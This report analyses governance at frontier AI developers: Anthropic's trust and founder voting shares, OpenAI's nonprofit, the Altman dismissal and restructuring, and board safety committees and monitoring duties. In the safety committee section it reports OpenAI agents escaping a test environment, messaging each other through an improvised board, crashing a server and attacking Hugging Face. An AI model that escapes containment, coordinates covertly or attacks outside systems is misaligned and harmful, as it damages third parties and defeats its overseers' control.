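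The Straits Times contrasts this arrangement with the listing of SpaceX, which concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. Spreading the vote over seven people protects the company against one founder's bad judgement. But the seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, and two of them are siblings, so they may not be much of a check on one another.

A founder's control also no longer depends on wealth. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. A founder who has given away most of their stock may care less about the share price, and so should find an expensive delay easier to accept. The effect is limited, because a typical founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and the remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion.

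Anthropic's suppliers have a lot of money in the company but little or no say in who runs it. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers in a $26 billion private stock sale alongside its IPO. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of stock. Withholding votes from such firms keeps them from electing directors, but they can still put pressure on Anthropic by raising prices or declining to lend more. Microsoft similarly put pressure on OpenAI in 2023 without a vote on its board.

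### Who can replace whom

Suppose the trustees become convinced that Amodei is about to release a dangerous model and will not listen. They cannot dismiss him. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, the trust's authority runs only through the make-up of the board. The trustees would have to proceed in steps:

1. They ask the four Class T directors to stop the release or replace the chief executive. The directors may refuse.
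2. The trustees remove the directors who refuse and elect others.
3. The new directors inform themselves, as their duty of care requires, and outvote the other three.

The second step could take weeks if the trustees have no candidates ready, and the model might be released by then. Trustees who took their emergency role seriously would keep a list of people willing to serve at short notice.

Vacancies weaken the trust until they are filled. If the trust removed one director and was slow to fill the seat, the board would have three directors from each side, and a motion to dismiss the chief executive would fail on a tie. The trust has four members while its fifth seat is empty, so the trustees could also split evenly over whether to act.

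Amodei could remain on the board after losing his job, because the founders' share gives them the right to elect the three directors whom the trust does not. He and his sister would then oppose the new majority with the founders' support.

The founders, for their part, cannot simply vote the trust's directors out, because only the trust can remove them without cause. The founders also cannot outnumber them by adding seats, since the Class T directors must be a majority of the authorised board. Management does have some influence over nominations. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, as Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*

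Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients in November 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. The trust could then elect only a minority of Anthropic's directors. It has since gained the power to install a board that could dismiss the chief executive, and if that happened, staff and business partners could respond as OpenAI's did.

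### Who can overrule the trust

The trust can do all this only for as long as it keeps its powers. The original documents contained three ways to change them:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

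Closing the directors' route was a sensible precaution, because after that point the trustees would have been making agreements with a board they had mostly chosen.

The supermajority route has attracted the most criticism. Anthropic designed the required majority to grow with the trust's powers. According to Longterm Wiki, the charter in force before the listing set the final threshold at 85% of the voting power, starting a year after the trust gained its majority. An alternative route required 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The 85% threshold was hard to meet because holders of just over 15% of the votes could block a change, but the alternative made the founders' consent especially important.

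The listing replaced this voting structure, so the old percentages are a poor guide to the new one. Libnanews notes that Class T has its own amendment conditions, separate from those for Class F. The founders' 50.1% is apparently not enough to get rid of the trust, since Mowshowitz reads the October filing as requiring the employees to join them. This would also explain the Class E stock, which has no economic rights and votes only on limited matters. It is probably meant to give employees a formal role in such decisions.

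#### Whether that makes the trust powerless

The best-known criticism, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, predates the listing. It pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a Harvard paper that compared Anthropic's trust with OpenAI's nonprofit and judged Anthropic's the better model. The paper also noted that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, which Fortune called a "kill switch".

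Anthropic and the trust's designers call the override a fail-safe. Such novel arrangements are rarely right at the first attempt, and the trustees choose their own successors. They might become careless, fall under the influence of a government or a rival, or use their seats for some cause unrelated to AI. Without an override, nobody could correct the trust if it went wrong, and both the company and the public would be stuck with the trustees.

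This is a good argument for having some override. It is a weaker argument for giving the override to the founders and employees, because the trust matters most when it disagrees with them. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei or stopped a very profitable launch, the people who could reverse the decision would be Amodei himself, his six co-founders and employees whose stock had probably just lost value. Anthropic's defenders could reply that many of its founders and staff joined because they worry about AI, and are more likely than outside investors to side with a cautious trust. That is plausible for now, but the company is growing quickly and new recruits may care less about the mission.

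The trust still has some power, because it can change the board by itself, while its opponents have to organise a large vote. In a listed company, they would have to do so publicly and explain their reasons. Many disputes would never reach a vote, because neither side would want the fight. The trust seems able to prevail over a chief executive who has lost the confidence of some colleagues, but not over founders and staff who are united.

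There is no public record of the trust forcing a decision that the founders opposed, so AI Lab Watch's demand for proof remains unmet. Anthropic expected the trust to intervene only in rare and extreme cases, so the lack of such a record does not show that the trust has failed. The 17 months without a trust-appointed majority are stronger evidence of failure, because filling the board was the trust's one routine task.

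### When the founders leave

The Class F share lasts as long as at least three founders remain eligible. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reports that eligibility depends on keeping a minimum number of shares, so a founder could lose it by selling or giving away too many. If fewer than three founders are eligible for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the share without paying for it.

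For example, if the number of remaining founders fell to two on 1 January 2030 and stayed there, the 450 days would begin at the start of April and the share would disappear in late June 2031. Unless other terms restrict it in the meantime, one or two people could direct 50.1% of the general votes for about a year and a half. Two remaining founders would have to agree, or the share would follow the Class A vote, but a single remaining founder would decide alone. The long transition gives investors and the trust time to prepare, but it also makes it unusually important who the last two founders are.

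After that, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. If the Class T share later disappeared too, a hostile buyer would need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the directors. Founders who worry about a reckless or authoritarian buyer have good reason to want this delay, but it would equally protect a careless board.

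Once enough founders have gone, the directors chosen by the trust would no longer face a founding bloc that controlled every other stockholder vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, though it would still only choose directors. The trust would be at its strongest when the fewest people who remembered why it existed were left to support it. Trustees who have deferred to the founders for years might find it hard to start acting alone.

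### Companies that foundations control

Trusts like Anthropic's are too new to have a track record. The closest long-running equivalent is the industrial foundation, a nonprofit that controls a business. These foundations are common in Denmark. Typically, a founder irrevocably gives a controlling stake to a foundation with a written purpose and its own board. Nobody owns the foundation, and a public authority supervises it. Many foundations hold stock with extra votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has roughly 28% of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes.

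*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that foundation-controlled companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than the others, although standard theory predicts that such companies should do badly because nobody in charge gets rich from running them well. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

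These comparisons are vulnerable to selection bias. A founder can only give a foundation a company that has lasted long enough to be worth giving, so weak companies drop out before they could count against foundation ownership. Founders who choose a foundation over a sale may also have been running their companies patiently for decades. The researchers can adjust for size, age and industry, but not for a founder's temperament. Longer survival also isn't always good, since a foundation can keep alive a business that ordinary owners would sensibly have closed.

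The studies weaken the objection that a company must decline once people with no personal stake control it. They provide much less support for the idea that such control makes a company safer for outsiders, because they measured survival, profits and debt rather than harm to the public. Unlike Anthropic's trust, a Danish foundation also owns a large part of the business and relies on its dividends for income, so its board has a strong reason to watch performance closely. Anthropic's trustees are motivated only by their sense of duty and concern for their reputations.

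*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compares foundations with one another, which avoids part of the selection problem. Companies performed better where the foundation kept some distance from their management, for instance by having different people on the two boards. Anthropic's trust does well on this measure because its trustees have no financial interest in the company and leave its management to the board. The finding is a correlation, however, and successful companies may find it easier to attract independent people.

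A controlling foundation can change a company's board quickly. In October 2025, the chair and six other directors of the drug company Novo Nordisk announced that they would leave after a disagreement with its controlling shareholder, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, over the make-up of the board. Less than four weeks later, the foundation's own chair took over as the company's chair. The foundation complained that the board had been too slow to respond to changes in the American market for weight-loss drugs.

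## Protecting the arrangement against later change and outside pressure

The Novo Nordisk Foundation prevailed because the directors who disagreed with it agreed to leave. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used a similar legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and within days most of them had lost their own seats. A power that looks secure in a company's documents can fail in four ways:

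- People with enough votes amend the document that grants it.
- They leave the document alone and move the assets or staff elsewhere.
- The people who hold the power don't find out in time that they need it.
- They do find out, but using the power would destroy the company, so they never use it or have to back down.

OpenAI's history contains a version of each.

### The nonprofit and the profit cap

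OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that ran on donations. It had no stockholders, so its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only other directors or the state's attorney general can sue the directors of such a nonprofit for breaching those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter of the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI and the law.

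Donations could not pay for OpenAI's research, so in 2019 it set up for-profit subsidiaries, sold stakes in them to investors, and moved its employees into them, giving the employees stakes too. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole group. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to 100 times what they had put in.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, so a 100-fold cap would have let it collect $1.3 trillion before the limit applied. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI had become one of the most valuable companies in the world, so it did little to weaken the commercial motive to launch the next product.

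### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

By autumn 2023 the nonprofit's board had shrunk to six people: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive.

1. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.
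2. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. The directors refused, and late on Sunday they named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
3. On Monday, Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it assured OpenAI's staff that it had jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go there unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too.
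4. Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed.

The directors lost even though nobody had found a flaw in their legal authority. The staff had the most leverage. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell stock to outside investors, and the sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. An employee with stock worth $1 million at the old price stood to get about $2.8 million. During the crisis, investors were pulling out of such sales and considering marking the stock down to zero. Skilled AI developers were also scarce, so employees who threatened to leave risked little.

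Microsoft supplied OpenAI's servers, and Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. If the staff had left, the directors would have kept legal control of an organisation with few people and an uncertain supply of computing power. The research they wanted to control would have continued at Microsoft, which no nonprofit controlled.

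The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. As Stokel-Walker notes, the review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted it. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its authority but in haste. It had not warned key stakeholders or given Altman a chance to respond, and it had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

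If this finding is right, the events of November 2023 are a poor test of whether a nonprofit board could stop a dangerous launch, because the directors were not trying to stop one. But the loss of trust still matters for safety, because a board that no longer trusts its chief executive cannot supervise safety well. Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

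Altman's return left the nonprofit's legal powers intact, but a lawful amendment soon threatened them. In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a significant stake. The initial proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI argued that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence.

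In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month, former employees, law professors and AI researchers asked both states to block the plan in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*. They argued that the nonprofit existed to ensure that the technology benefited humanity, so no sum could compensate it for losing control of the company building that technology. The price was also in dispute, since a group led by Elon Musk had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February.

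OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). But it had already abandoned the part of the plan they most disliked. On 5 May, after pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, it had announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

Jennings had a say because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In October 2025 both states agreed not to object to the revised plan. Their main conditions appear in Delaware's announcement and in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI:

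- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock, Class N. It alone can appoint the commercial company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, issue other stock that votes on directors.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the commercial board. One of them chairs the safety committee, which can halt a release.
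- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The Foundation also holds 26% of the company, worth about $222 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Investors now hold ordinary stock, without the old cap on their profits.

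These terms protect the Foundation against amendments and asset sales it opposes much better than the old structure did. They offer less protection if the Foundation itself is willing to yield, because its board may give up the Class N stock. California would probably get notice first, but it has no veto under the memorandum and would have to go to court to stop the change. The state and OpenAI can also agree to end the memorandum.

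Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports Weissman's point. In September 2026, the Foundation added Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, as a director. He attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

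Microsoft has also given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, as Fortune (2025) reported, so OpenAI can more easily buy computing power elsewhere. But OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a contract of that size will still give Microsoft influence over OpenAI.

### Musk v. OpenAI and the planned listing

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued in 2024 and accused its leaders of "stealing a charity". He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind the conversion. Capital Brief reported that he also sought more than $180 billion in damages; The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) gives a lower figure.

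On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that Musk had known of the conduct as far back as 2021. The jury decided only whether the claims were timely, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable promise. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

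The case suggests that private lawsuits are a weak defence against gradual change. Donors who sue early have little harm to point to, but if they wait until the change is obvious, they may miss the filing deadline. Delaware also doesn't let donors sue to enforce the fiduciary duties of a nonprofit's directors, which makes an active attorney general more important.

The verdict removed an obstacle to selling stock to the public. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, which has not yet taken place. The company had not decided on timing and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026).

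OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion since its founding, was not close to profitability and would reportedly burn through more than $100 billion by 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). It will probably need to raise more, and investors may pay less for stock that cannot elect the board. If they ask for votes, the Foundation will have to decide whether to share its most important power, and many of the directors who decide will also be responsible for raising the money.

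### Bargaining before the sale: DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

DeepMind's founders never gained the independence they wanted, because they were still negotiating for it after Google had bought the laboratory. According to The Wall Street Journal, they argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, and proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use.

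Google had little reason to agree, since it owned DeepMind and was paying its bills. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and Google waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which makes any later separation harder.

Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream company known for its progressive politics, got better terms because it negotiated before Unilever bought it in 2000. Its board has 11 seats (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*). Unilever filled two, and the nine independent directors chose their own successors. Only a majority of the independent directors could have one of them removed. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept nearly everything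 else, including the power to appoint the chief executive.

For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. The board claimed in its own legal complaint that its objections made Unilever drop a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008. If true, this is a rare case of a mission board changing a management decision.

In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to stop selling the ice cream in the West Bank and other territories that Israel captured in 1967. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised to stay in Israel through a different arrangement, over the board's objections. Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it also published disappointing results around that time. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities.

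In June 2022, before the contract ran out, Unilever transferred to the licensee the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. The board sued and later settled. Unilever thus got its way without abolishing the board or amending its powers. In 2025 it stopped funding Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation and spun off its own ice-cream brands. That December, Ben & Jerry's introduced term limits and removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and most of the independent directors left.

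Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They think the same happened at OpenAI in 2023, after which many of its most safety-minded researchers left, some to start competitors. Critics usually worry that such boards will do too little. Fried and Reiter warn that they may also do too much, because nobody can replace the directors or measure how well they serve a vague mission.

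The Ben & Jerry's case supports this warning better than OpenAI's does. WilmerHale did not find that safety concerns caused the dismissal, and researchers may have had several reasons to leave. Fried and Reiter also know of only three companies where self-appointed guardians can override investors in such a sharp conflict. The third, Anthropic, has had no comparable crisis. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

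### Whether profit pressure always wins

In December 2023 Tallarita wrote in the Harvard Business Review that even "creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much investment. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on his argument and concludes that the drift towards profit may be inevitable.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for a tendency in listed companies. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to raise profits by, for example, polluting more. Each small stockholder knows that their own decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution feel little responsibility and accept. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and increase pollution themselves before it comes.

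A private AI developer has no such crowd. According to the Harvard chapter, the pressure is likely to come from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own stock and also provide something the company cannot do without. Startups pay them partly in stock because they can't afford to pay entirely in cash, so the people most able to cripple the company also have a large financial interest in its growth.

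OpenAI's history fits much of this. The company dropped its profit cap, its nonprofit came close to losing control, and the board that defied staff and Microsoft gave way within days. Toner and McCauley, who sat on that board, concluded in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives.

But money may not explain the staff revolt. The directors had dismissed a popular chief executive without a proper explanation, and the company seemed about to collapse. Employees on fixed salaries might have signed the same letter. The chapter presents its account of what happened as speculation.

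The restructuring fits less well with the claim that drift is inevitable. Investors got the profit cap removed, but the nonprofit kept its control and gained enforceable written rights. Profit pressure was at least as strong in 2025 as in 2023, but this time the opposition included two state governments, which did not depend on employees who held stock and could leave for Microsoft.

Companies elsewhere also suggest a narrower version of the argument. Fried and Reiter point out that mission-driven bodies control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, none of which has outside investors, and that Novo Nordisk has investors but its foundation's mission fits their interests well. Drift seems most likely where a company depends heavily on outside investors who want something different from the mission. Frontier developers are at risk on both counts. Calling drift "inevitable" still goes too far, partly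 because the prediction has no date, so its supporters can always say that a surviving structure hasn't eroded yet.

### What the protections cost

Most measures that protect a cautious board would protect a mistaken board just as well, which is why Anthropic kept a way to override its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

**Supermajority votes** make a charter harder to amend. Under the Delaware Code, a charter clause that requires a larger vote can only be changed by that same larger vote, so a smaller majority cannot remove the requirement first. But such a clause would not have protected Ben & Jerry's, because Unilever used powers it already had. The requirement must also cover asset sales, mergers and new voting stock, as the Foundation's approval rights do, or it can be bypassed. Supermajority votes also make mistakes harder to correct. If a charter banned the release of models that failed a certain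 test, and the test proved worthless, a minority of the votes could keep the ban in place.

An outside guardian, such as an attorney general, is useful when insiders agree to drop a protection. This safeguard has the best evidence, since OpenAI announced one plan and adopted another after two attorneys general objected. But they could intervene because OpenAI had begun as a charity. A company that was always for-profit would have to give an outsider similar rights by contract, and few investors would welcome that.

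Guardians also have their own aims. California's memorandum begins with OpenAI's commitment to keep its headquarters in the state, which has little to do with safety. Attorneys general are elected politicians who may know little about AI, although the memorandum lets California hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The company would find it difficult to remove a guardian with poor judgement.

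Staggered terms, like those planned for Anthropic's board once the founders' share is gone, slow down both hostile buyers and stockholders who want to remove careless directors. They would not have protected OpenAI's directors in November 2023, who resigned under pressure rather than being voted out. A limit on how long directors may serve can even make a board easier to clear out, as Mittal's removal shows.

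Companies can reduce the pressure from staff equity by changing how they pay people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses awards in which employees receive more shares if the company meets its safety goals. These awards require someone to measure safety, and they typically pay out after three years, while some harms may take much longer to appear. The chapter also cites research finding that executives whose pay is tied to environmental and social goals almost always hit their targets, probably because boards set easy ones.

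Paying staff in cash would avoid the problem, but the company would have to raise it. One proposal is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another is cheap debt that turns into stock if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Both would give stockholders a reason to defend the mission, but few investors are willing to buy such debt, and a frontier developer needs tens of billions of dollars.

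Weakening the staff's leverage has another drawback, because employees may be the cautious ones. They can threaten to resign to stop a reckless chief executive as well as to rescue a popular one, and they often know about a danger before the board does.

Preparation is the easiest way to keep a board's power from being too destructive to use. OpenAI's old board could have documented its reasons, found a permanent successor and spoken to Microsoft before dismissing Sam Altman. A company can also arrange a second supplier of computing power in advance. But the more people a board consults, the more likely the chief executive is to hear of the plan and start organising staff and investors against it.

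## Giving the board a safety committee and the information it needs

Directors cannot make use of their preparation if they hear about a decision only after managers have carried it out. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors had the legal power to stop the launch, but they did not know in time that they might need to. A board safety committee, a group of directors who oversee the safety and security of the company's AI systems, is supposed to ensure that directors hear about such decisions in time to act.

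### What goes into the mandate

A safety committee has only the powers the board delegates to it, and the board can usually take them back. Its main advantage is time. A full board has to get through the accounts, executive pay and acquisitions in one meeting, while a committee of three or four directors can spend a day on one model's test results and meet again shortly before the launch. They can also question staff without the chief executive present, who usually sits on the full board. The drawback is that the other directors may stop thinking about safety because they see it as the committee's job.

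The committee's usefulness depends on its mandate, the document in which the board sets out the committee's powers. The full board can ignore a committee that only advises. If the committee can make decisions, the mandate must define what happens when it fails to reach one. Suppose four members split evenly over a new model. If a launch requires the committee's approval, the tie blocks it, but if the committee has to vote to halt a launch, the company can go ahead. Requiring approval also helps a committee that managers have not kept informed, because they cannot launch without asking it. But this rule could delay an urgent security fix while the company looks for enough members to hold a vote, so it needs an exception for emergencies.

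Members also need ways to learn things that the chief executive has not told them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony is one side of a bitter dispute, but a part-time director who heard about the model only from the chief executive would have had little chance of finding out who was right. The committee's mandate can let members speak to testers alone and see the test results before managers summarise them.

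A listed company in the United States must let its audit committee hire its own advisers, and must pay for them. A safety committee has no such automatic right, so its mandate has to grant it. Otherwise, members who want an outside laboratory to repeat a test must ask the managers who want to launch the model to pay for it.

Regular meetings are too slow for some events, so the mandate should also say what staff must report between them, and how quickly. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over a weekend. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from advocates who think the company's restructuring was a major loss for the public, describes the earlier warnings. In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June responders linked suspicious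 activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack came the following weekend.

A committee that met once a quarter could have missed all of this. If a rule had required responders to report such activity to directors within a day, the committee would have known about two weeks before the attack. But people can only report what they recognise, and the team that saw the messages in May did not understand their significance. Requiring staff to report every oddity would not solve this, because part-time directors would soon have more reports than they could read.

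### The duty to monitor

Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to want such reports. The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but it offers little protection to directors who never looked at a problem. The *Caremark* case (1996) concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged kickbacks to doctors. In it, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that informs them about legal compliance. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*.

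A stockholder can show a breach by proving that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it provided. In both cases the stockholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Neither a poor system nor a disaster proves bad faith. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for more than two decades judges dismissed most such suits early.

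*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a suit could get past that stage. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, temporarily closed its plants and had to take money from an investor on terms that diluted its stockholders. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers must report problems. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes gave no sign that the directors had heard of them. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a company that made only ice cream, because food safety was "mission critical", and let the case proceed.

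The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that they treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. The court let both kinds of claim proceed, that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it ignored a warning. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, so neither produced a verdict that the directors had acted in bad faith.

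A frontier developer could hardly deny that safety is central to its business, especially Anthropic, given what it told investors about existential risk. Directors who received no regular reports on dangerous capabilities would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's directors. A stockholder with only a few shares could probably sue, because the public benefit statute's ownership threshold applies only to suits over balancing. The company can shield its directors from damages for ordinary carelessness, but not for bad faith.

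To keep a case from being dismissed, stockholders must give specific facts, which they usually take from the minutes and papers they are entitled to inspect. A regular agenda item therefore gives directors valuable legal protection, even if the discussion is shallow, and a board can satisfy much of the duty with a committee that meets, takes notes and changes nothing. Directors who ignore a serious warning are at greater legal risk, which gives them a reason to act on bad news but also a reason to prefer reports that contain little of it.

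The duty also covers legal compliance much more clearly than it covers danger in general. Blue Bell and Boeing both sold products under detailed safety regulation. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery declined to hold directors liable for failing to see the size of a business risk. An AI model can be dangerous even when its developer breaks no law, and a board that overlooked the danger might defend itself on that ground. New statutes are starting to cover more of these dangers. As Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, if it fails to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework. Monitoring OpenAI's legal compliance therefore includes monitoring whether it follows that framework.

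#### Harm to people outside the company

Hundreds of people died in the Boeing crashes, but the stockholders sued over what the crashes had cost Boeing. Any damages in such a case go to the corporation, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. The duty to monitor thus protects outsiders only indirectly, when harm to them leads to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company.

This works badly for the worst risks from AI. An accident that kills a million people may cost a company's stockholders no more than one that only bankrupts it, because a company can't lose more than it has. Some harms, such as a fraud that criminals committed using several models, may never be traced to a particular developer. Directors do breach their duty if they knowingly let the company break the law for profit, even when nobody holds the company liable, but this again requires a law that prohibits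 the conduct.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit may have broader duties. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, they owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". An attorney general could argue that directors who fail to monitor safety breach their duty to the public, whether or not the company loses money. No court has tested this argument against an AI developer's directors.

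### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee was weak at first. The company announced it in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling future AI systems, resigned. Fortune (2024) described Altman as taking charge of a team with the same task as the one he had dismantled weeks earlier. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would first review the company's processes for 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board. Its members included Altman, whose work it was supposed to examine, and five of his senior staff.

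As a result of the review, Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), and OpenAI described it as an independent oversight committee in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

| From | Members | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Altman and five staff; Paul Nakasone and Zico Kolter join later | Recommends to the full board |
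| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Can delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| October 2025 | The same four | Can require changes, up to halting a release |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

The phrase "along with the full board", which Jay Peters quoted in The Verge, left unclear whether the committee could delay a model if the other directors disagreed. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) stated without that qualification that the committee had the authority to delay a release until it had resolved its safety concerns.

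The October 2025 memorandum with California mainly made these powers harder to remove. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed what the committee could already do. The committee's authority still comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors passed in September 2024. But the memorandum keeps it as a committee of the nonprofit, so the commercial company's directors cannot abolish it or replace its members. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee an "effective approval right" by contract over the commercial company's actions on safety and security, and to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

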